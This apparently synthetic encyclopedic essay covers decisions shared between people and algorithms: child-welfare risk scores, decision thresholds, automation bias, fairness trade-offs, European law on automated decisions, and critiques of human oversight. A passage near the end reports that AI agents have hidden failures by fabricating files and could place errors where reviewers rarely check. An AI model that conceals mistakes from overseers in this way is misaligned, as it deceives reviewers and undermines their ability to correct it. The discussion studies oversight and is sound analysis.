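# Decisions shared between people and AI: who decides, whose values count, and whether human review reduces bias

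## How a decision is divided between a person and a machine

A joint decision is one to which both a person and an automated system contribute. For example, a judge may set bail after seeing a defendant's risk score, or a radiologist may read a scan that software has already marked. Usually the system supplies a recommendation (a score, label, ranking or piece of advice), and the person either follows it or departs from it, which is called an override. In some other arrangements, the system decides most cases and no person reviews them.

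The debate over human and mechanical judgement is much older than AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same things, such as who would do well in training or break parole. In nearly all of them the formula did as well as the clinician or better. Meehl also described the standard exception, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. A formula may give a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Much of the later debate is about how often such facts arise in real cases, and how often people wrongly think they have found one.

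### A hotline for reports of neglect

American child-welfare hotlines receive over 4 million calls a year, about 15,000 of them in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county's Department of Human Services must investigate reports of abuse in the strict sense (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). It can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect or a risk of harm. An unnecessary investigation burdens a family that has done nothing wrong, and a missed case can end in a child's death.

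Since 2016, child welfare call screeners in Allegheny County have used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes how it works. The screener records the allegation, checks the names against county records and runs the tool, which turns administrative data on the household into a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk" notice instead of the number, and the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to close the report. Supervisors can override either default and often do. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff followed 61 percent of the automatic decisions to investigate, according to the *Impact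 Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County DHS, 2019). The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

### Prediction and decision

The score estimates how likely something is. Deciding what to do about it is a separate step, but the two are easy to confuse because the software shows them on one screen.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish between human and machine judgment in a way that also applies to the hotline. A model predicts only from recorded data. A person can use the same records plus unrecorded details, such as a defendant's remorse or a hotline caller's odd hesitation. Noise, such as tiredness or a vivid detail that predicts nothing, also affects the person's prediction. Human and machine predictions therefore differ for both good and bad reasons. The decision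 also involves considerations other than prediction. A judge may care about deterrence or retribution, and a call screener may properly ask whether the county investigated this family last month or has the staff to do so now.

The event the model predicts also matters. The county's public page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the training data record a narrower event, whether a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years. The data therefore count a child harmed at home as a negative case if no judge orders removal, and include mistaken removals as positive cases. An early version also predicted whether anyone would report the family again, but the county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

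### Where the cut-off comes from

Suppose that the prediction is as good as it can be. The county still needs a rule for acting on it, and a little arithmetic supplies one. Let p be the probability that the child is in danger, F the cost of a false alarm (investigating a safe family) and M the cost of a miss (leaving a child in danger). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the county investigates, it errs only when the child is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it closes the report, its expected cost is p × M. Investigating is the cheaper course when

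(1 − p) × F < p × M,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the county should investigate when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and the county should investigate families at 10 percent risk, even though nine out of ten of them will turn out to be safe.

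Doctors often encounter this reasoning in reverse. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That urologist acts at a risk of 10 percent, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, whether or not they have thought of it that way. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk were at least 50 percent treats the two errors as equally bad. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) doubt that many men would require a risk that high.

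Every cut-off therefore reflects a value judgement, even one left at a software default. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates for criminal reoffending that make a miss from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. In the formula, those figures give thresholds from about 28 percent down to about 6 percent. Two officials could agree that a defendant's risk is 15 percent and still reach opposite decisions because they weigh the two errors differently, and more data on reoffending would not settle their disagreement.

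Some designers make the judgement explicit. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that advises on when to offer a donated kidney outside the normal waiting-list order so that it isn't wasted. The system has an adjustable number for how bad it is to depart from the order needlessly, compared with risking the loss of a kidney. The main analysis sets this number at one half, so the kidney stays in the normal order only if its chance of early acceptance is at least two in three.

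The simple formula needs two qualifications. The first is that correct decisions can have costs too, since an investigation is intrusive even when the child really is in danger. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting irregular heartbeats, accounts for this by defining F as the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct all-clear, and M as the extra cost of a miss over a correct alarm. If an investigation costs 1 whether or not the child is in danger, and a miss costs 9, the threshold rises only slightly, from 10 percent to 1 / (1 + 8), or about 11 percent.

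The other qualification matters more. The formula works only if p is a real probability, and many scores are just rankings. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a version of the Allegheny tool in which each step from 1 to 20 stands for a twentieth of cases, ordered by predicted risk. A case that scores 20 is among the riskiest, but the predicted outcome may still be far from certain. The county's cut-off at 18 still implies some ratio between the two errors, but nobody can work it out without the probabilities behind the score. The age rules are easier to interpret. A low score never closes a report by default when a child under seven lives in the home, which makes sense if missing harm to a small child is worse than missing harm to an older one.

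### Ways of dividing the work

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that in the most common arrangement, the system advises and a trained person makes the final decision. The person may see the recommendation before studying the case. This is quick, but the score may influence everything the person notices afterwards. Alternatively, the person may have to record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, and may then revise it. This takes longer, but it records an independent opinion, so an auditor can later tell what the machine changed. The Allegheny hotline falls between the two, because screeners have heard the allegation before they run the tool but have not yet committed to a judgement.

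Under deferral, the system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person, typically those in the middle range of risk, where a check is worth the effort.

A system can also act on every case while a person monitors it and has the right to step in, much as a pilot watches an autopilot. Unlike advice, which has no effect until somebody adopts it, a monitored system's decision stands unless somebody objects. Allegheny's two defaults are closer to monitoring than to advice, even though the county describes the tool as support for professional judgement. Both advice and monitoring count as human oversight, meaning that a person reviews the output and can reject or change it. Legislators have begun to require such oversight for some uses.

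Full automation is at the far end of the range, where nobody reviews individual cases. People still shape the outcome by choosing the data, the event to predict and the threshold, but they make these choices once in advance and apply them to everyone.

### Too much trust and too little

A right to override helps only if people use it in the right cases. Research on how they fail to do so grew out of aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and several colleagues tested pilots and students in simulated flight tasks with automated aids that sometimes failed. Participants missed problems when the aid gave no alert, and they followed wrong prompts that their other instruments contradicted. Both errors are examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

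De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error, and both apply easily to the hotline. A screener makes an omission error by closing a report full of alarming detail because the tool did not flag it. A screener makes a commission error by opening an investigation because of a high score, even though the caller's account plainly shows that the records belong to another family.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people discount a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than the human alternative. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found the two tendencies in different kinds of task. Studies of automation bias tend to involve diagnosis, where there is a truth the person could in principle check, while studies of aversion tend to involve forecasts of what people will do, where even the best predictor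 is often wrong. Screening is largely forecasting, so a screener will see even a good tool make repeated mistakes, and any single mistake is little reason to discount its advice.

Lee and colleagues also note algorithm appreciation, in which laypeople give the same advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person.

An override rate does not show why people overrode the machine. Allegheny staff rejected 39 percent of the automatic decisions to investigate. The reason could be reluctance to rely on the algorithm, a large number of cases in which staff knew something decisive that the algorithm did not, or a shortage of investigators. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise note that a screener who overrides a score may still trust it as a measure of risk but decide that something else matters more in that case.

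### Three things called bias

Automation bias is a habit of the person, but people who call a decision or a system biased usually mean something else, and often several things at once. Birhane (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines algorithmic bias broadly, to include inaccurate, disparate and discriminatory outcomes. It helps to distinguish these three when judging a joint decision.

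A systematic error is a tendency for predictions to be consistently too high or too low. The tool makes one if it overstates the risk for families who use public clinics, because the county holds more records on them. A disparity is any difference between groups in decisions or error rates, such as a higher rate of investigation for Black children than for white children. Discrimination is worse treatment because of group membership when the relevant facts are the same. An example is a screener who receives two reports that match in everything that bears on risk and opens a case only on the Black family.

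Systematic error, disparity and discrimination can each occur without the others. A model that overstates everyone's risk by the same amount errs systematically but may favour nobody. A disparity can come from real differences in danger, which may themselves have unjust causes. Objecting to the disparity requires a further moral reason, a matter the textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* discusses at length. Equal rates can hide discrimination if a screener is harsh towards one group and that group has fewer serious reports. In practice, it is hard to know what "relevant facts held equal" means. If judges have removed Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, then removal is a biased measure of danger, and a model that predicts removal perfectly will reproduce the bias.

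### Why two measures of fairness conflict

Even people who agree on all this can disagree about which disparity to remove, and sometimes they cannot remove both. Predictive parity requires that the same share of flagged families in every group turn out to have a child in danger. Equal error rates require that the tool flag the same share of safe families in every group and miss the same share of endangered children. For example, there might be two groups of 100 families, with children in danger in 50 families in group A and 20 in group B, and a tool that catches 80 percent of the dangerous cases in each group and is right about 80 percent of the families it flags in each.

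| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a child in danger | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| False alarms | 10 | 4 |
| Safe families | 50 | 80 |
| Share of safe families flagged | 20% | 5% |

A safe family in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as a safe family in group B. The county could equalize the two rates by raising the false-alarm rate in group B to 20 percent, but it would then flag 16 safe families there along with the 16 dangerous cases, and only half of the flags in group B would be correct.

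The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, involved two different measures of fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Chouldechova showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score with predictive parity must have different false-alarm rates, different miss rates, or both. In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If predictive value and miss rates were equal, that difference alone would make the false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan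 and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off, except where base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had run into conflicts between fairness criteria by the 1970s. They also prove, more generally, that when the data of two groups differ, a model can pass any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another.

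The arithmetic is the same whether a tool decides, a screener decides, or the two decide together. A supervisor who overrides flags in group A can lower that group's false-alarm rate, and better information about each family would reduce every error in the table. But as long as the base rates differ and some errors remain, the supervisor also has to choose which of the two equalities to give up.

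## The case for giving a person the final say

Some people would let a call screener overrule the score even if the score predicted better on average. They argue that the screener may know facts the score doesn't include, that someone must answer for mistakes, that the family should have a chance to object, and that anyone whose life the decision changes is owed respect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) covers these reasons in its list of nine roles that a lawmaker might want a person to play, which also includes preserving jobs. The three law professors take no side on whether people should keep the final say, partly because they disagree among themselves.

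### Facts the system never received

The oldest argument, Meehl's broken leg, is that a person may know a decisive fact that the system leaves out. Crootof and colleagues give a medical version. Software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion in an emergency. That assumption fails if the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or if the clinic has no blood to give. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate or choose another treatment. For the argument to work, doctors only have to notice when the software's assumptions do not hold, even if the software generally predicts better than they do.

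A related argument applies even when the system has every fact. Any general rule gives a bad answer in some case that its makers did not foresee. Aristotle called the remedy equity, and wanted the judge to decide such a case as the lawmaker would have done if present. Crootof and colleagues report that some people believe only a human can work out what is fair in these cases. Solove and Matsumi (2023) come close to that view in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, and so reject the common argument that human judgement is so flawed that machines are bound to improve on it.

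Almost every case has something unusual about it. An official who adjusts for each oddity no longer treats like cases alike, and also loses accuracy whenever the oddity predicts nothing. In a 1957 article, Meehl allowed clinicians to overrule a formula when the situation was as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

The argument also assumes that the person has more information than the system. That is true when the system is a risk score built from a few database fields, but it may not be when the system is a language model that reads the whole file. AUSPUBLAW (2025), an Australian public law blog, discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. At least one human referee reviews each draft, and the state hopes to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The referee's only extra information is then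 whatever the documents leave out, and five minutes is little time to consider it. A referee who agrees with the draft only has to sign it, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. This gives a busy referee a reason to agree.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

Suppose an automated system wrongly cuts off a family's benefits. The engineers did not foresee the case, no official saw it, and punishing software achieves nothing. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. People normally deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control, and when a system learns its behaviour from data, there may be no such person.

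When a named official has the final say, the family can ask that official for reasons, and a superior or a court can impose consequences. Some people fear that officials will hand unpleasant decisions to an algorithm to escape blame, and this arrangement also removes that temptation.

Crootof and colleagues accept that reviewers can fairly carry this responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the decision. But organisations can also blame a reviewer who has none of these. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it.

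In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The display showed which station was steering, but in such small type that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

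The argument from responsibility therefore supports human review only where the reviewer could really have decided otherwise. Responsibility may also lie with the officials who set the Allegheny cut-off at 18 and chose the defaults, because they affected far more families than any single screener does. A law could hold those officials accountable without requiring anyone to review individual cases.

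### A chance to object

Recent American proposals for regulating AI have mostly set rules for whole systems, often rules that apply before a system is used. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions about them. Their model is due process, the constitutional principle that government must hear people before it takes something important from them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, and that an impartial official must decide and give reasons.

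A hearing is useful because the person affected often knows a fact that the decision-maker lacks. It also makes the law more legitimate by letting people tell their own story and answer the case against them. MIDAS, the software used by Michigan's unemployment agency, offered no such hearing. It flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody checked. If no answer came, the system began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no official involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong, according to Crootof and colleagues. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of review, and a 44 percent error rate is still a serious problem. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every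 finding of fraud.

People also need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it. One argument for having officials decide is that they can give reasons where a complex model cannot. But an official who does not understand the model's score can only guess why it was high, and the claimant may then answer the wrong point on appeal.

The main objection is that a decision can be contestable even if no person made it. A speed camera can issue a fine as long as a magistrate will hear the appeal. The argument does require someone with the authority to change the result, and enough help for people to reach that person. A right of appeal does not help people who never open the letter, as happened in Michigan.

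### Being judged by a machine alone

Some people would object to an AI system deciding alone whether to send somebody to prison, even if it made fewer mistakes than any official, gave clear reasons and allowed an appeal to a person. They usually object on grounds of dignity. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave warned in 2001 that people's "data shadows", the images of them held in records, might come to carry more authority than the people themselves. On this view, a machine that judges people by their records treats them as objects, while a human judge can recognise them as fellow human beings. Another legal scholar, Mireille Hildebrandt, adds that the same data can always be used to compute a person in more than one way, so people need a practical right to reject a computation or have it done differently.

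Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the argument from respect from a weaker one. In the strong version, human involvement in itself makes a decision more humane. In the weaker version, it does so by supplying context, a hearing or someone to hold responsible, so the argument largely repeats the other arguments for human involvement. Critics of the strong version answer that people can also treat each other as objects, as when an official approves forty files an hour. Insisting on a human judge may also lead to more wrongful detentions if the judge makes more mistakes than the machine, and wrongful detention is itself a serious indignity.

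*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) extends these doubts to the whole case for giving a person the final say. Huq observes that no jurisdiction has precisely defined the right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq considers the possible justifications for the right, finds each inadequate, and instead proposes a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

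Someone who holds the strong version can reply that judgement by a person is part of what makes a decision better. They then need to explain what respect consists of, because human review can feel fair to people without treating them any better, and experiments have tested only whether it feels fair. Anyone who relies on the other arguments has to show that reviewers catch errors, answer for them and listen.

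### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

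The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that gives banks a score for how likely each customer is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

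The Court disagreed, holding that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect on the customer was also significant, because the German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low enough. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a "determining role".

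The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling closed that gap and confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It did not ban credit scoring, because the German court still had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

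The ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out, and it left open how heavily a bank must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. It is enough if a poor score leads the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Allegheny staff often override their tool's defaults, and a European court could rule either way on a tool like that. The ruling makes override rates legally important, because an organisation whose staff almost never depart from a score will struggle to show that they make the decisions.

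*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) argues that this right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity. It calls for other legal mechanisms to support human agency, since having a person in the loop is no longer enough.

### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR is mainly about whether a person takes part in a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates what that person must be able to do. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and courts, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

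Most of the duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

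Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this as an attempt to remove bias from human oversight by law. This attempt is modest, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still give in to it. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer sets each reviewer's daily caseload.

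None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force a few days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

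### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced most of it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act drops the principle that a machine should not decide alone for most significant decisions, so organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate them fully. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone merely sign off does not avoid the safeguards.

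*The Digital Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), from a network of digital rights groups, reports that the European Commission has also proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. It adds that a draft compromise between the member states left that change out.

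## The case that human review is a weak safeguard

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's public policy school, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he disputes the assumption behind the laws described above that a reviewer with the power to change a decision will catch the machine's mistakes. He concludes that the policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm.

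### From a reviewer to a false sense of security

Some of the 41 policies, like Article 22 of the GDPR, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others allow the algorithm as long as staff may depart from it. The strictest also call for "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that staff understand the algorithm, weigh other information and can overrule it.

Green first argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. A token sign-off is enough to get around a ban on fully automated decisions. In many experiments, people with discretion accept bad advice from an algorithm and reject good advice. Explaining the algorithm to them often raises their trust in it without making them better at spotting its errors. Green also told the Financial Times that reviewers have many cases and tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems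 with algorithm oversight* (2025).

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, gives similar evidence. British police who used a facial recognition system believed it identified suspects correctly about three times as often as it did. In an online experiment that Walter ran with two colleagues, participants could not identify wrong recommendations or improve on them.

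Even when reviewers cannot do the job, promising human review lets an agency answer doubts about an algorithm and adopt a tool it would otherwise struggle to defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected that the judge had used a COMPAS score in sentencing him. The state's Supreme Court allowed such scores, with written warnings about their limits, provided that they did not determine the sentence. The court relied on judges to make up for the score's weaknesses. A model at Austria's employment service sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and it lowered the predicted chances of women and disabled people. The service likewise defended the model by pointing out that caseworkers had the final say.

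Finally, when something goes wrong, front-line staff get the blame. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a shop's security video. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had done poor work, but the chief had also said that the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. Blaming the detectives diverted attention from the decision to use the software.

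The evidence is strongest for the first step, although Green accepts that some of it contradicts that step. Many of the experiments also tested lay volunteers rather than officials. The other steps rely more on individual cases in which officials used a reviewer's presence to defend a tool. These cases do not show how often this happens or whether the agencies would have adopted the same tools anyway.

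### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes overseeing the institution instead of relying on the individual reviewer. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using any algorithm for that kind of decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need empirical evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

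Under this rule, Allegheny County would have had to show in advance that screeners make better decisions with the score than without it. It would also have had to show that supervisors mostly correct mistakes when they override the defaults, not just that they can override them.

The proposal has its own difficulties. A short trial may not predict how staff will behave after three years of routine use, and a majority may approve a tool that mainly burdens a minority. Delay also does harm if the officials who decide in the meantime are less accurate or more biased than the algorithm would be. Still, the agency would have to justify its choice of tool before anyone was harmed, whereas under a rule that only requires a reviewer, it tends to face that question after an accident.

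### How blame reaches the nearest person

A moral crumple zone is an operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this can result from the way organisations divide control and responsibility, even when nobody is deliberately looking for a scapegoat. As automation takes over more of the work, the operator controls less of it but remains responsible for all of it under the rules.

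Elish's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take control. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbus aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Many American news reports still focused on the pilots' confusion.

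The certification rules also made the pilots seem at fault. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The autopilot had therefore not failed under those rules, even though the handover was the dangerous moment, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver may have been watching a video at the time, so she bears some of the blame. But her job was to watch a car that usually drove itself and take over in a sudden emergency, which people do badly. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

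Elish does not think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. Press reports blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the accident becomes news at once and they could see that something was wrong. A caseworker who approves a recommendation despite contrary evidence in the file faces much the same risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for failing to catch a chatbot's recommendation of a drug the patient should not take.

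Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. Experiments give the idea some support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) compared how people judge a mistake made by two humans with one made by a human and an AI doing the same work. Participants assigned more of the responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI, although nothing in the scenario gave them a reason to. Some earlier studies found that people blamed an algorithm more than a person for the same error, so the result may depend on whether people judge the human and the AI as teammates or separately.

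### Why even a brief review reassures people

Recent experiments suggest that many people give little weight to the difference between careful human review and a formality, so an agency may benefit from offering only the formality. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people consider an algorithmic judge less fair than a human one. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether human review closes that gap.

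Their two experiments, with 7,651 participants in total, covered sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated the fairness of a decision made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. In a seminar summary of an earlier draft, Hermstrüwer (2026) explains that the researchers assigned these conditions at random and also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

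Adding even minimal human review removed the fairness gap among white participants and among conservatives, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. The experiments do not establish why, but people who already distrust the courts may find a judge's presence less reassuring.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), suggests that thorough human involvement does make decisions seem fairer. Participants rated the fairness of decisions in predictive policing, school admissions and the matching of refugees to places. They gave the highest ratings to decisions in which a machine helped and a person was closely involved. But even when the person did little, they rated the joint decision just as fair as one that a person made alone.

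Supporters of human review can take these results as good news. People are more willing to accept a ruling, even one that goes against them, when they think the procedure was fair, and courts need that acceptance. Participants may also have had good reason to think that a judge with the final say will stop the worst mistakes, even after a brief review.

Chen and colleagues also warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. If the public trusts a brief review as much as an hour-long one, a court with a long backlog has little reason to choose the longer review. The experiments did not measure how many serious errors brief reviews catch, so they do not show whether those reviews deserve that trust.

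### Reviewers who get out of practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI gradually weakens the abilities that oversight needs, so a reviewer who starts out competent may not remain so. They focus on AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. In a benefits office, for example, an agent might collect the records, check eligibility and draft the ruling, whereas an older tool would have produced only a score.

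An AI agent is harder to review than a single score because it produces plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them. It may also repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users get tired and start approving requests without reading them properly, which is known as approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system does more.

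Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use human approval as a training signal. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the developer counts that approval as a success, and training then favours plans that are easy to skim. Agents have also hidden their failures, for instance by fabricating files. An agent that could predict what reviewers rarely check could hide its mistakes in those places.

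Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to AI agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. Others expect better-trained AI to make close oversight unnecessary, but training that relies on human ratings depends on the judgement that Mitchell and colleagues believe is getting worse.

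Their evidence on loss of skill is suggestive but not conclusive. Some of it is programmers' own accounts. One study found reduced brain connectivity, but in people writing essays with a language model, not in people checking decisions. The feedback loop is a prediction. It is easier to establish that people have difficulty keeping up in practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can work at superhuman speed and take irreversible actions, and that supervising them closely removes much of the reason for using them.

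### Is imperfect review better than none?

Defenders of human review can accept most of these criticisms and still want to keep it. Walter agrees that reviewers often fail, but cites De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that child welfare call screeners overruled many erroneous scores. For a family that would otherwise face a needless investigation, a reviewer who catches some mistakes is better than no reviewer.

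That holds only if reviewers do not introduce too many mistakes of their own. Suppose that a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those but also reverses 5 percent of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 105. In general, let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. If all errors are equally bad, review reduces harm when

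c × e > f × (1 − e).

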